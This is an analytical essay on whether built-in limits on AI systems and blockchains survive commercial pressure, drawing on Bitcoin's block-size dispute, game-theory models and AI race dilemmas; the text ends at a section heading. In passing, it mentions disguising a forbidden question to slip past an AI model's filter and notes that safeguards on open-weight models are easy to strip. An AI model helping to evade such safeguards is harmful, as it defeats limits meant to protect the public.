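# Can built-in limits on AI systems survive commercial pressure to remove them? Evidence from blockchains and AI

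## What a capability ceiling is and who can change it

A capability ceiling is a limit that people deliberately build into a system so that it does less than it technically could. For example, a governor limits a lorry's top speed. AI developers already use some ceilings, and researchers have proposed others.

A compute cap limits the computing power used to train or run a model. This is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the total used in training as a key determinant of what a large model can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require official approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.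 By the paper's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted maximum, so the ban would rule out repeating work that developers have already done.

A rate limit caps how much one customer may use a service in a given time. In 2025, for example, the AI company Anthropic set a weekly limit for subscribers to its Claude models. A blocked function is a task that a model could do but that its supplier prevents. When Anthropic launched the model Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it blocked almost all queries about biology and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the danger of biological weapons as the reason. The model had the ability, since it outperformed experts on some highly complex biological tasks in the company's own assessments. Anthropic also offers the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted,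 as Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) proposed making a future general AI safer by limiting its computing power and memory, so that its abilities would not exceed human ones by several orders of magnitude. But engineering cannot settle whether a developer would keep selling slow arithmetic to customers who wanted fast arithmetic. A safety limit is useful only if it stays in place when removing it would be profitable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, makes a similar argument about AI safety in general. Existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, it argues, and better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt them.

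Commercial pressure is the gain that users, customers, investors or rivals expect from lifting a limit, and what they do to get it. AI companies have faced such pressure for only a few years. Blockchains, the shared ledgers behind digital currencies such as Bitcoin, have faced it for longer, and much of that history is public. In *An Empirical Study on Governance in Bitcoin's Consensus Evolution*, Notland, Nowostawski and Li (2023) reconstructed 34 rule changes between 2009 and 2022 from developers' emails, forum posts, chat logs and marks that miners left in the ledger.

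### Limits for safety and limits that save money

Some ceilings, such as Anthropic's weekly usage limits, provide very little evidence about resistance to pressure because the supplier wants to remove them too. In the announcement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the company said it expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers and explained that a few heavy users were "very costly to support"; one had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a $200 plan. In May 2026 Anthropic announced a deal with SpaceX that secured more than 220,000 additional chips, and it doubled the five-hour limits on its coding tool the same day. Customers had wanted more usage and the company had wanted to sell it to them, but it had been short of chips.

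The biology block is a different sort of limit. Anthropic knew that it would frustrate legitimate users, and it regards biology and medicine as the field where AI can do the most good, so the block worked against something it wanted. A rough test for telling the two kinds of limit apart is whether the supplier would keep the limit if extra capacity were free. Motives can be mixed. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic also gave account sharing and the reselling of access as reasons for its weekly limits. But when a limit exists mainly to save money, keeping it serves the supplier's interest, so its survival is not evidence that the supplier can hold out against that interest.

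### How a blockchain holds a limit in place

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies. New transactions go into batches called blocks. Each block carries a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone who altered an old block would have to redo every later block.

Full nodes are the computers that matter most for a limit. Each one stores the chain, checks every new block against the consensus rules that decide whether a block is valid, and rejects any block that breaks a rule. No central office does this checking. *Block Chain*, a chapter of Bitcoin's developer documentation, describes each full node as keeping only the blocks it has validated itself.

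Bitcoin miners produce blocks by racing to solve a computational puzzle. The winner adds the next block and collects newly created coins plus the fees that users attach to their transactions. Ethereum, another large blockchain, instead relies on validators, who deposit coins and are picked partly at random by the system (Yiu, 2021, *An Overview of Forks and Coordination in Blockchain Development*). When two valid Bitcoin blocks compete for the same place, nodes follow whichever chain comes to contain more computing work.

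Developers write the software that all of these people run. Exchanges, the firms where customers trade coins for ordinary money, decide which coins to list. According to Notland and colleagues, developers propose rules, full nodes check blocks against them, miners enforce them, and users, including exchanges, choose which network to join. One firm can have several of these roles at once.

### One miner, one oversized block

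Suppose every full node applies a rule that no block may exceed 1 megabyte (MB). Ten miners with equal computing power are competing, and the chain has reached block 100. One of them, Ada, wants the extra fees from a larger block, so she assembles a 2 MB block 101, solves the puzzle and publishes it.

Each full node checks the block's size, finds it too large and discards it, so the newest block on the node's chain is still number 100. The other nine miners keep working, and one of them soon publishes a 1 MB block 101, which the nodes accept. Ada has paid for the electricity, but she cannot spend her reward because it exists only in a block that no exchange recognises.

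On 29 January 2017, the mining pool of Bitcoin.com, a group of miners who share their rewards, produced a block 23 bytes over Bitcoin's limit of one million bytes. The network rejected the block and the pool lost its reward of 12.5 bitcoins, according to crypto.news' *Why Roger Ver’s Mining Pool Lost 12.5 BTC because of a Bug*. The cause was a software bug, but the nodes would have rejected the block in the same way if the pool had been deliberately challenging the rule.

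More computing power does not make nodes accept a block that breaks the size limit. If seven of the ten miners build 2 MB blocks, their chain will soon contain the most work, but nodes that enforce the limit compare only valid chains, so they will follow the three miners who obey it. Bitcoin aims for a block every ten minutes and adjusts the difficulty of its puzzle every 2,016 blocks, which normally takes two weeks. With 30% of the miners left, blocks would arrive about every 33 minutes until the next adjustment, which could be nearly seven weeks away. The other seven miners will have created a second currency, worth only what people will pay for it.

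This is also why counting nodes can mislead. Anyone can cheaply start a thousand of them, but a node matters when an exchange, a merchant or a large holder relies on it to decide whether a payment has arrived. That is presumably why Bitcoin Magazine says "economically relevant nodes" enforce the limit.

Notland and colleagues nonetheless place the final power over permanent rule changes with the miners, though users must adopt the changes. One of their cases does not quite fit this view. In 2015, miners with about half of Bitcoin's computing power had said they were ready for a stricter signature rule but were not checking that blocks followed it. Full nodes rejected the invalid blocks that resulted, and several large miners lost more than $50,000 of income. Miners can halt a chain by leaving it, but they cannot make other people accept the blocks they produce.

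Ada would collect the fees from a bigger block, while everyone who runs a full node would pay to store and check it. The block limit therefore restrains someone who would profit from lifting it, for the benefit of others. Among the AI examples, it is closer in this respect to the biology block than to the weekly allowance.

### Why tightening is easier than loosening

When a consensus rule changes, part of the network runs the old software for a time while the rest runs the new. The result depends on whether the change tightens or loosens the rule.

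If the new rule is looser, say 2 MB instead of 1 MB, old software rejects the new blocks. This is a hard fork, and it can end in a chain split, where two blockchains share a past but follow different rules. If the new rule is tighter, say 0.5 MB, old software still accepts the new blocks because they also satisfy the 1 MB rule. This is a soft fork. If six of Ada's ten miners adopted the tighter rule and ignored larger blocks, their chain would outgrow the other one, and every old node would follow it without upgrading. So miners with a majority of the computing power can tighten a limit, but loosening one without a split requires almost everyone to upgrade.

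Supporters of a change usually measure their strength beforehand by signalling, in which miners mark their blocks to show they are ready. *Block Chain* gives 75% or 95% of computing power as the typical thresholds. The alternative is a flag day, a preset date when nodes start applying the new rule regardless of what miners have signalled.

An accident in March 2013 showed this asymmetry. A new version of Bitcoin's main program unintentionally accepted blocks that older versions rejected, and the chain split. Staying with the new version would have required every miner, node and user to upgrade, and Mt. Gox, then the largest exchange, was among those still on old software. Going back required only that most of the computing power return to the old chain. Developers and pool operators settled on the old version in an online chat, where one operator said he could restore the old chain's majority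 by himself. The stricter rule prevailed because it was easier to agree on. Notland and colleagues also read the episode as a case where concentration among developers and pools made governance faster.

People who cannot get a limit lifted can still copy the chain's history, change the rule and carry on separately, as the founders of Bitcoin Cash did in 2017 after the long dispute over Bitcoin's block size. *SoK* (Kiayias and Lazos, 2022), a survey of blockchain governance, notes that such splits divide engineers and computing power and can reduce the value and security of what remains. Ethereum Classic, which came out of a split in Ethereum, later suffered attacks by parties who had gathered most of its computing power.

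### Who can lift a limit

Bitcoin's block size limit is a consensus rule, so changing it requires agreement among many parties with no common authority over them. Fewer parties control most other capability ceilings.

Ethereum's gas limit, which caps the computation in one block, is an operator-set limit that block producers change by a running vote. Whoever proposes a block may set the limit up to 1/1024 above or below that of the previous block, so it settles where validators who want it higher balance those who want it lower. More than half of the validators can therefore raise it by changing a setting, without a hard fork, as The Block's *Ethereum hits 45 million block gas limit in latest scaling move* explains. If all validators raised it as fast as they could, the limit would double in about 710 blocks, which takes less than two and a half hours at one block every twelve seconds.

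Changing a default setting requires no vote. By default, Bitcoin Core, the most widely used full-node program, does not pass on some transactions that the consensus rules allow. According to *Transaction Relay Policy*, part of the program's documentation, these restrictions are local to each node, its operator can configure them, and they do not apply to transactions in blocks. An operator can therefore remove a restriction without asking anyone, and a miner who includes such a transaction still produces a valid block. An operator can also restore a limit that the developers have loosened. *doc* (Bortlesboat, 2026), a proposed edit to Bitcoin Core, added a reminder of the old default limit of 83 bytes for data attached to a transaction, so that operators who preferred it could return to it more easily.

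The same number can belong to either kind of rule. *EIP-8261* (Busa, 2026), a proposal for coordinating future increases in Ethereum's gas limit, at first required blocks to match a scheduled figure exactly. A later draft made that figure a maximum that nodes would enforce as a consensus rule. The present version only recommends the figure, and the software warns operators who exceed it but still uses their setting. Busa rejected having the software silently hold operators to the figure because "it implies a network ceiling that does not actually exist".

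A single company usually controls the limits on an AI service. Anthropic blocked biology on Fable 5, and in August 2026 it decided to narrow the block. It consulted experts, but no customer or rival could veto either decision. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that an independent auditor check a cap on the share of computing power that AI companies devote to making models more capable, set at 15% in one version. Auditing makes a breach visible, but it does not by itself take control of the cap away from the company.

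A company can also give up its control over a model's limits by publishing the model's parameters. Anyone can then download and alter this "open-weight" model, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the safeguards on such models as relatively easy to remove.

The remaining parties that could control a ceiling are governments. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, governments would control the compute cap, and a council initially made up of the United States and China would govern the agreement. The draft deliberately requires few parties to approve a modification so that the agreement can respond quickly, for instance if better algorithms make training runs below the cap dangerous, but this would also make it quick to raise the cap. Governments also face competitive pressure. In September 2026 President Trump rejected an industry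 proposal to slow the development of the most advanced models, arguing that America must stay ahead of China. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that the executive behind the proposal conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries may not be achievable.

### How a dispute over a limit can end

A dispute over a ceiling has four possible outcomes, whoever the keeper is. The limit is kept if it stays where it was, as when Ada gives up and returns to 1 MB blocks. It is raised if the people in charge of it officially loosen it, as when the whole network moves to 2 MB. It is bypassed if the rule stands but users get what they wanted around it. For example, they might settle small payments in a separate system and record only the totals in blocks, or disguise a forbidden question so that an AI model's filter misses it. The limit is abandoned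 if users move to a system without it, so that the old rule still applies but to very little activity.

A real case can fit more than one of these categories. Anthropic's revision of August 2026 cut the number of biology queries that Fable 5 handed to the weaker model by about 85%, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. The company had raised the limit for ordinary health and classroom questions and kept it for the research it was most worried about. Exit, meaning departure for a system without the limit, is also a matter of degree. A minority splitting off does not show that users have abandoned the original rule. Whether they have depends on how large the group is and what happens to it after it leaves. "Kept" needs the most care of the four, because a limit also stays in place when nobody is trying to lift it, and its survival then is not evidence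 that it could withstand commercial pressure.

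## What economic models predict

A miner who wants larger blocks has to guess what the other miners will do, because coins on a chain that nobody else extends are worth nothing. *The blockchain folk theorem* (Biais, Bisière and colleagues, 2018) models this problem as a game.

After every new block, each of M miners chooses which existing block to build on. A miner holds the coins it earns until a random moment when it needs money, then sells them all. The reward from a block is then worth G(K), where K is the number of miners working on the chain that contains the block. G rises with K, on the assumption that buyers trust a chain more when more miners work on it, and G is zero when K is one or zero.

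If Ada and her nine competitors all build on a single chain, each of them does better by staying. If Ada alone builds on a different chain, each block she finds there earns her G(1), which is zero, instead of the G(10) it could have earned on the shared chain. The same is true for each of her competitors, so nobody moves.

The same reasoning applies to any chain the miners expect each other to use. All ten may even abandon several valid blocks, and the rewards in them, because each expects the others to. Biais and colleagues compare this with the accidental split of March 2013, when the pool BTC Guild returned to the old software and gave up rewards it had already earned. A pool that expected the old branch to win had reason to switch early, because further blocks on the other branch would earn it nothing. Bitcoin's price fell from about $48 to $36 while miners worked on both branches, which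 fits the assumption that a divided chain is worth less.

Now the miners can choose between software with a 1 MB limit and software with a 2 MB limit. The model has two equilibria, one with all ten miners on the old limit and one with all ten on the new limit, and the miners' preferences do not determine which occurs. All ten could want bigger blocks and still keep small ones, because none of them would move alone. They could also all move to a rule that none of them likes. So a limit may survive for years simply because everyone expects it to, and be abandoned quickly once that expectation changes.

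### When a split lasts

Some splits do last. In the model, this is mainly because miners already own coins that would lose value if they left. Suppose seven of the ten miners start a new chain that branches off a few blocks back, while three stay on the old one. For simplicity, let G(K) = K, so a block is worth 7 on the new chain and 3 on the old.

Ada is deciding whether to be one of the seven. Each block she finds in future will be worth 7 − 3 = 4 more if she leaves. But leaving also cuts the old chain from four miners to three, which takes 1 off the value of every block she owns only there. If she expects to find 10 more blocks before she has to sell, she gains 10 × 4 = 40 by leaving. So she leaves only if fewer than 40 of her blocks would lose value.

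In general, let n be the number of blocks a miner expects to find before selling, and v the number of its blocks that exist only on the old chain. A lasting split requires both of the following, which the paper calls Condition 1:

- For each of the K miners who leave: n × [G(K) − G(M−K)] > v × [G(M−K+1) − G(M−K)]
- For each of the M−K miners who stay: n × [G(K) − G(M−K)] < v × [G(M−K) − G(M−K−1)]

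K must also be at least M/2 + 1, or six of the ten, because nobody gives up old coins to join a smaller chain. The miners must also be large, because a tiny miner would not affect the value of its coins by leaving. Bitcoin roughly fit this description in January 2018, when ten pools had about 95% of the computing power.

Coins from before the branching point exist on both chains. In the example they are worth 7 + 3 = 10, the same as before, so they give Ada no reason to stay. This matters for disputes over limits because a planned change of rules normally branches off the newest block, when no miner yet has any blocks that exist only on the old chain. That makes v zero, so all ten should follow the majority. Old earnings cannot start such a split, but they can make it harder to reverse later, as each side accumulates coins on its own chain.

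A strong private preference can start a split. In an extension of the model, some miners get an extra benefit b from the old rules, perhaps because their equipment suits them or because they believe in them. If K of the M miners leave, these miners hold out when b is at least G(K)/G(M−K) − 1. With seven leaving and three staying, b must be at least 7/3 − 1, or 1.33, so a holdout has to value a block under the old rules at 2.33 times its market price. Biais and colleagues apply this to the minority that refused, on principle, to reverse a theft on Ethereum in 2016. By January 2018 the minority's chain, Ethereum Classic, had about 5% of Ethereum's computing power, and its coin traded at about 3.5% of Ethereum's price. *Blockchains, Coordination, and Forks* (Biais, Bisière and colleagues, 2019) finds both the urge to coordinate and the protection of old earnings in Bitcoin's 2017 splits.

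The gain of 4 per block is probably too high, because it assumes that the puzzle is equally hard on both chains. Each chain adjusts its own difficulty. Once both have adjusted, a miner on a chain with seven equal miners finds a seventh of its blocks, worth 7 each, while a miner on a chain with three finds a third of its blocks, worth 3 each. Both earn an average of 1 per block interval, so the larger chain no longer has an advantage. Biais and colleagues describe this effect but do not solve for the resulting equilibrium. The effect suggests that a minority chain that survives its first few weeks is safer than their main result implies.

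A more serious gap is that the model leaves out users and exchanges. It derives a coin's price from the number of miners, but in practice miners also choose coins by their price. The model explains why miners move together, but it cannot show who wins when miners and users want different things.

### Owners who can change the rules and members who can refuse

Arruñada and Garicano's *Blockchain* (2018) compares a platform that one owner controls with a platform whose members can refuse an update. An owner can change the terms after members have invested in the platform and can no longer leave easily. The owner makes such changes too readily, because much of the harm falls on other people. Members of a blockchain can protect themselves by continuing to run the old software, but this right of refusal also makes it hard to adopt changes that would benefit nearly everyone.

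This means an arrangement that stops a company from dropping a capability ceiling under pressure will also stop it from correcting one that was badly drawn. If five rival institutions had each held a veto over changes to Anthropic's biology block, students with ordinary health questions might still be getting the weaker model.

Participants in a blockchain can refuse a rule change, but whoever loses the dispute can also copy the ledger and leave. In *Blockchain Economics*, Abadi and Brunnermeier (2018) ask how much this weakens the rules. Unlike Biais and colleagues, they leave the decision to users.

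Each user in their model wants to be where the other users are, dislikes fees, and has a stake in the existing ledger, such as coins, a credit history or a seller's rating. An ordinary rival cannot reproduce that stake. When the pull of other users is strong, everybody stays with the incumbent as long as

α × (L_A − L_B) < S

where L_A and L_B are the fees of the incumbent and the rival, α measures how much users dislike fees, and S is the average stake. If α is 1, the stake is worth 5 and the rival charges nothing, the incumbent can charge almost 5 without losing anyone.

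A chain split copies the whole ledger, so users hold the same coins on both sides and S falls to zero. Even a slightly better offer then moves every user. The miners follow because they see where the users have gone and can earn nothing on a chain without users. Copying also gives users a reason to take an interest in the new coin, because they already own some of it, whereas they would have to buy an unrelated currency.

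Abadi and Brunnermeier mostly treat L as a fee, but they let it stand for any policy that burdens users, such as inflation. A limit that makes users wait longer or pay more appears to fit that description. If it does, a limit on a ledger that anyone can copy should be about as strong as users' preference for it. Users will ignore a copy with rules they like less, so the old rules stay in force. For example, people who value small blocks because they want to check payments on their own computers have no reason to switch to a version with big blocks.

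Perfect mobility is an idealisation, because copying the ledger does not copy the exchange listings, merchants or developers. The simplest version of the model also assumes that all users want the same thing. When their tastes differ, both chains can survive. In *The economics of blockchains*, Brunnermeier and Abadi (2018) give Bitcoin Cash as an example of competition by copying and warn that a community that can split easily may do so repeatedly.

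The result also depends on anyone being free to become a miner. If instead a single outsider can copy an incumbent's ledger but must pay to enter the market, the incumbent can respond by cutting its fee to zero. The outsider then earns at most one period's income, so it stays out if entry costs more than that. The incumbent's own position is worth ten times one period's income if each period's income counts for 90% of the one before.

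A small group of suppliers might hold a limit in place the same way, if each threatened to drop it as soon as another did, so that the first to drop it would have an advantage only briefly. Bitcoin's miners cannot do this because newcomers would ignore the arrangement, but AI companies might be able to, since only a few can train the most advanced models. The threat may fail, however, because carrying it out means removing the limit. Companies that sincerely believe the limit prevents a disaster may not want to do that, and their rivals may guess this.

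### How many parties have to agree

Whether a limit survives can depend more on how many parties must agree to remove it than on how willing each party is to do so. Suppose five parties must all agree to remove a limit, and each agrees with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The limit is removed with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Now suppose any one of the five can remove it alone, and each independently does so with probability 0.2. The limit survives only if all five leave it in place, which has probability 0.8⁵, so it is removed with probability 1 − 0.33 = 0.67. Removal is twice as likely in the second case, even though each party is only a quarter as likely to choose it.

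With equal eagerness the contrast is extreme:

| Chance that each party wants the limit gone | All five must agree | Three of five must agree | Any one may act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0003 | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.9997 |

A majority vote amplifies the view most parties already hold, so it protects a limit well while support for removal is low and hardly at all once support is high.

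*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the unilateralist's curse, a problem that arises when any one of several well-meaning parties can act alone. Each party estimates whether an action would do good, some estimates are too high, and the most optimistic party decides for everyone. If each of N parties independently has probability p of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For an action whose harm equals one standard deviation of the errors in the estimates, four independent judges are enough to give it about an even chance of happening. The paper also describes the reverse problem, in which any one party can prevent something useful, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. Arruñada and Garicano find this reverse problem in blockchains.

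Commercial pressure differs from their model in two ways. A company may remove a limit because doing so is profitable, without misjudging anything. Their model also assumes that actors' errors are independent, while a shortage of investment or a rival's new product affects every company at once.

Vetoes protect a limit less when commercial pressure affects every party at once. If all five parties react identically, they act as one, and the chance that they all agree to remove the limit rises to 0.8. Where any party can drop the limit alone, identical reactions lower the average risk from 0.67 to 0.2, but if one party drops it, all five do, leaving no careful competitor to turn to. Pressure can also make each party more likely to drop the limit, even if they decide independently. If the chance that each veto-holder agrees to removal rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the limit falls with probability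 0.77. Where parties can act alone, raising each one's chance of dropping the limit from 0.2 to 0.5 makes the probability that at least one does so 0.97.

Repeated attempts also make a limit more likely to be removed. Three independent attempts, each with a 0.33 chance of success, would remove it with probability 0.70. Real attempts are rarely independent, since people who refused last year tend to refuse again, so a committed holdout protects a limit better than these figures suggest. Five firms with the same investors and customers probably protect it less than five independent vetoes would.

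### Whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

AI developers cannot veto each other's models, so they are in the weak position where any one of them can act alone. But they watch each other, and what one does changes what the others want to do. A common view is that they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this view and rejects it. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating if the other does too.

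In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Each hunter does best by hunting whatever the others are hunting. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, argues that a race to build superintelligent AI could be like this.

He imagines two countries. If yours builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction. If the rival does, the chance is 60%, and any survivors live in a world that the rival leads. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%. When the rival is rushing, you have reason to rush as well, because coming first lowers the risk and gives you a better world if humanity survives. But when the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%. You may decide that leadership isn't worth the added risk and hold back even without a treaty.

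How strong the preference is depends on what the surviving worlds are worth. Let a world that your country leads count as 1, a world that the rival leads as 0.5, a shared one as 0.75 and extinction as 0, and suppose that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. Your expected results are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

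Your best choice is to do what your rival does, whether that is holding back or rushing. With these numbers, you do better by holding back if you think there is more than a 46% chance that your rival will too. Two countries may be able to reach that level of confidence. But if you have five rivals and each independently has an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is only 33%. You then do better by rushing, even though you expect any given rival to hold back.

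*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also models two states that can race or pause, and allows the costs of winning to exceed the benefits. It cites work by Katzke and Futerman, who call the race a trust dilemma. If they and Carlsmith are right, expectations help drive the race, so a government that announces that its rival is bound to cheat makes cheating more likely.

All of this assumes that the players believe in the danger, but some do not. A country that thinks the risk of extinction is 1% whatever anyone does sees no benefit in waiting. It will rush even if its rival holds back, and it would not sign an agreement for both to slow down. Carlsmith acknowledges this situation and calls it worse than either game. One such country can be enough to make both rush, because a rival that believes in the danger but is certain the other will rush is in the right-hand column of the table, where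 rushing is the better choice.

Companies may fit the stag hunt less well than countries do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which an unsafe developer earns 2.4 per round against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. A safe developer earns 1 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one. Being unsafe therefore always earns more in the short run, and two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones. Only the risk that builds up over the whole race changes this. Two developers who are always safe can expect 59 each over the race, while two who are never safe can expect 68 × (1 − p), where p is the chance that a developer loses everything to the accumulated risk. Both do better by being safe if p exceeds about 13%.

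That risk falls on the developer itself, but if a customer uses a model to make a weapon, most of the harm falls on strangers, and the developer's own p could easily stay below 13%. Neither company would then want a common limit, even if they trusted each other more. Making companies liable for the harm would raise p, and a law could impose the limit on all of them at once. Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about regulation within a country because solving coordination problems that private firms cannot solve is an ordinary job of the state. No equivalent authority exists between countries. A company acting alone can still slow down while it is ahead, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but once the lead is gone it must speed up or fall behind.

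### Predictions for each kind of limit

Together, the models make a definite prediction about what happens to each kind of limit when people press to remove it. The right-hand column lists results that would count against each prediction.

| Kind of limit | Expected outcome under pressure | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus rule on a blockchain | Kept on the original chain, while dissenters copy the ledger and leave; abandoned only if most users follow them | Miners loosen the rule over the opposition of users and exchanges |
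| Operator-set limit | Raised soon after a majority of operators wants it, without a split | The limit stays put for years although most operators want it higher |
| Default setting | Bypassed as soon as some operators can profit, even if most keep the setting | Operators forgo an easy profit for years |
| One company's limit on its own service | Raised when keeping it costs the company more than it gains; limits that save money go first, once capacity grows | A company keeps a costly limit while customers leave for rivals |
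| Parallel promises by rival companies | Kept while each expects the others to comply; abandoned in quick succession after one important rival defects | Companies hold to a promise for long after rivals have dropped it |
| Safeguards in an open-weight model | Bypassed almost at once, because one capable person is enough | Popular models circulate for months with their safeguards intact |
| Limits built into chips | Kept against most buyers, but bypassed once one of them finds a method that others can copy | Valuable chips stay limited although a cheap method is public |
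| Compute cap under a treaty | Kept while the main governments believe in the danger and can check on each other | The cap survives although a major government openly doubts the danger |

The entry for treaties is the least certain, because having fewer members makes it less likely that one will leave but more likely that all will agree to raise the cap. If two governments must both agree to raise it, and each is willing with probability 0.8, they raise it with probability 0.64, almost twice the probability for five governments. If instead the treaty fails when either government leaves, and each leaves with probability 0.2, it fails with probability 0.36, about half the probability for five.

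The models of miners and of users make different predictions about who decides whether consensus rules change, and Bitcoin's history can test them. If Biais and colleagues are right to focus on miners, a large majority of miners should be able to change the currency's rules as long as they expect each other to switch. Abadi and Brunnermeier's model predicts instead that miners will follow users to whichever rules the users choose. Testing this requires a case in which most of the computing power backed a higher block size limit and many users did not.

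## Bitcoin's block size dispute, 2010 to 2017

For its first twenty months, Bitcoin had no deliberate limit on block size. Blocks were limited only by the network's maximum message size, about 32 MB, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *Weight units*. In 2010 Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, capped blocks at 1 MB, effective 7 September. Transactions cost almost nothing then, so an attacker could have filled blocks with junk that every full node would have to store. Real traffic was so low that the cap inconvenienced nobody.

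Within a month the developer Jeff Garzik published a patch that raised the cap to 7 MB, so that Bitcoin could one day handle as many payments as PayPal. Nakamoto told people not to run it, because their nodes would no longer agree with everyone else's. Nakamoto wrote that it would be safer to put a higher limit into the software long before it applied, for instance from block 115,000, which was more than half a year away, so that old versions would be obsolete by then.

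Morgan (2017), in *The Great Bitcoin Scaling Debate*, a timeline sympathetic to larger blocks, argues from a message by Nakamoto that the cap was never meant to stay at 1 MB while computers got faster. Bitcoin Wiki's *Block size limit controversy* reads the same message as an explanation of how an increase could work, not as a promise of one. Nakamoto left the project in 2011, and after that nobody had the authority to settle the question.

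The cap had no effect until 2013, because older versions of the software contained a forgotten database limit that held blocks to roughly 500 to 750 KB. This hidden difference between versions split the chain in March 2013. Developers then scheduled a hard fork to remove the limit, and in May the network loosened it without dispute. So Bitcoin's participants can loosen a consensus rule together when nobody wants to keep it.

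### The first attempts to raise the limit

By August 2015 the network carried about 120,000 transactions a day in blocks averaging 0.45 MB. Stress tests had shown a practical maximum of about 200,000 a day. *BIP 99 and a half* (2015), one of many proposals to raise the block size limit, predicted congestion in 2016.

Gavin Andresen, to whom Nakamoto had handed the project, first wanted 20 MB blocks. Most of the large payment and exchange companies that took a position agreed, including Coinbase, BitPay and Xapo. A few smaller ones, such as the exchange Paymium, preferred to let blocks fill up and fees rise. Chinese mining pools objected to 20 MB because many of them had slow connections to the rest of the world, and a block that travels slowly may lose to a competitor's. They proposed 8 MB, and Andresen accepted (Brave New Coin, *Bitcoins new block size limit solidifying at 8 megabytes*).

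*Increase maximum block size* (Andresen, 2015) proposed raising the limit to 8 MB on 11 January 2016 at the earliest, then doubling it every two years until it reached 8,192 MB in 2036. The increase would take effect two weeks after 750 of 1,000 consecutive blocks signalled support. Andresen chose the 75% threshold so that no single large mining pool could veto the change.

In August 2015 Andresen and the developer Mike Hearn put this rule into Bitcoin XT, a rival version of the node software. Andresen had said that April that he might "have to throw my weight around", but he had less influence than he thought, and XT failed. The response of BTCChina, a large mining pool, illustrates why. Its head of engineering supported the 8 MB plan but said the pool would not run XT, which he considered experimental. He wanted the developers of Bitcoin Core, the standard program, to adopt the plan instead,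 but they refused.

Miners showed more interest in Garzik's BIP 100, which would have let them vote on a limit between 1 and 32 MB. Notland and colleagues found that miners signalled support for it in more than 60% of recent blocks, a higher share than for any other proposal for larger blocks but short of the 75% it needed. Hearn quit in January 2016, complaining that miners thought switching software would be disloyal and feared that news of a split would frighten investors. The coordination model of Biais and colleagues predicts this behaviour, with miners staying with a rule they dislike because each expects the others to stay.

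In February 2016, Bitcoin Classic proposed a smaller change, a single increase to 2 MB. *BIP proposal* (Andresen, 2016) kept the 75% threshold and lengthened the notice period to 28 days. Morgan puts miners' support for Classic at 75% on 11 February, but this must mean declared support, since no such signal appeared in the blocks. On the same day, a group of companies and pools with about 90% of computing power published a letter refusing to run any contentious hard fork. They asked the Core developers for a plan to raise the limit instead.

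This led to a meeting in Hong Kong later that month. After more than eighteen hours of talks, pools that produced over 80% of blocks agreed to run SegWit, a soft fork that Core had proposed. In return, several Core developers agreed to write code for a hard fork that would raise the block size limit to about 2 MB. They expected SegWit in April, the hard fork code by July, and its activation around July 2017 if the community strongly supported it.

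Neither side delivered on time. The developers had signed as individuals, so they could not commit their colleagues, and the hard fork code won little support. SegWit came out in October 2016, six months late. The miners thought the developers had broken the deal and were slow to activate SegWit.

### Why some people wanted small blocks

Small-block supporters wanted ordinary people to be able to run a full node. At one block every ten minutes, full 1 MB blocks add about 53 GB to the chain each year. Full 8 MB blocks would add about 420 GB, and the 8,192 MB blocks that Andresen's schedule allowed from 2036 would add about 430,000 GB. If only companies could afford to store and check that much data, everyone else would have to trust those companies to tell them which rules the chain followed.

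Andresen replied that computers and connections would keep getting cheaper, and that the number of nodes was falling mainly because people preferred lightweight wallets on their phones. He was probably right about the wallets. But his schedule would have committed Bitcoin to raising the limit for twenty years based on a forecast, and lowering it later would have required most miners to agree.

Experience led some people to change their minds, including Jameson Lopp, an engineer at the wallet company BitGo. He supported larger blocks in 2015, and attackers knocked his home internet connection offline because he ran a Bitcoin XT node. In *Reflections Upon Bitcoin's Block Size Debate*, he recalls changing sides in 2016 after finding that even BitGo's specialists struggled to keep up with busier blockchains. He reduces the dispute to a choice between low transaction fees and a low cost of checking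 transactions.

None of this shows that 1 MB was the right limit. In February 2016, researchers in a Cornell-based group recommended 4 MB, based on how fast blocks could travel across the network. Their figure supports neither the existing limit nor the 8 MB plan. In January 2017, Luke Dashjr, a Core developer, proposed cutting the limit to 300 KB and raising it slowly until it reached 1 MB again in 2024. This would have been a soft fork, so a majority of miners could have imposed it, but they had no reason to want it.

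### How SegWit raised the ceiling without breaking the old rule

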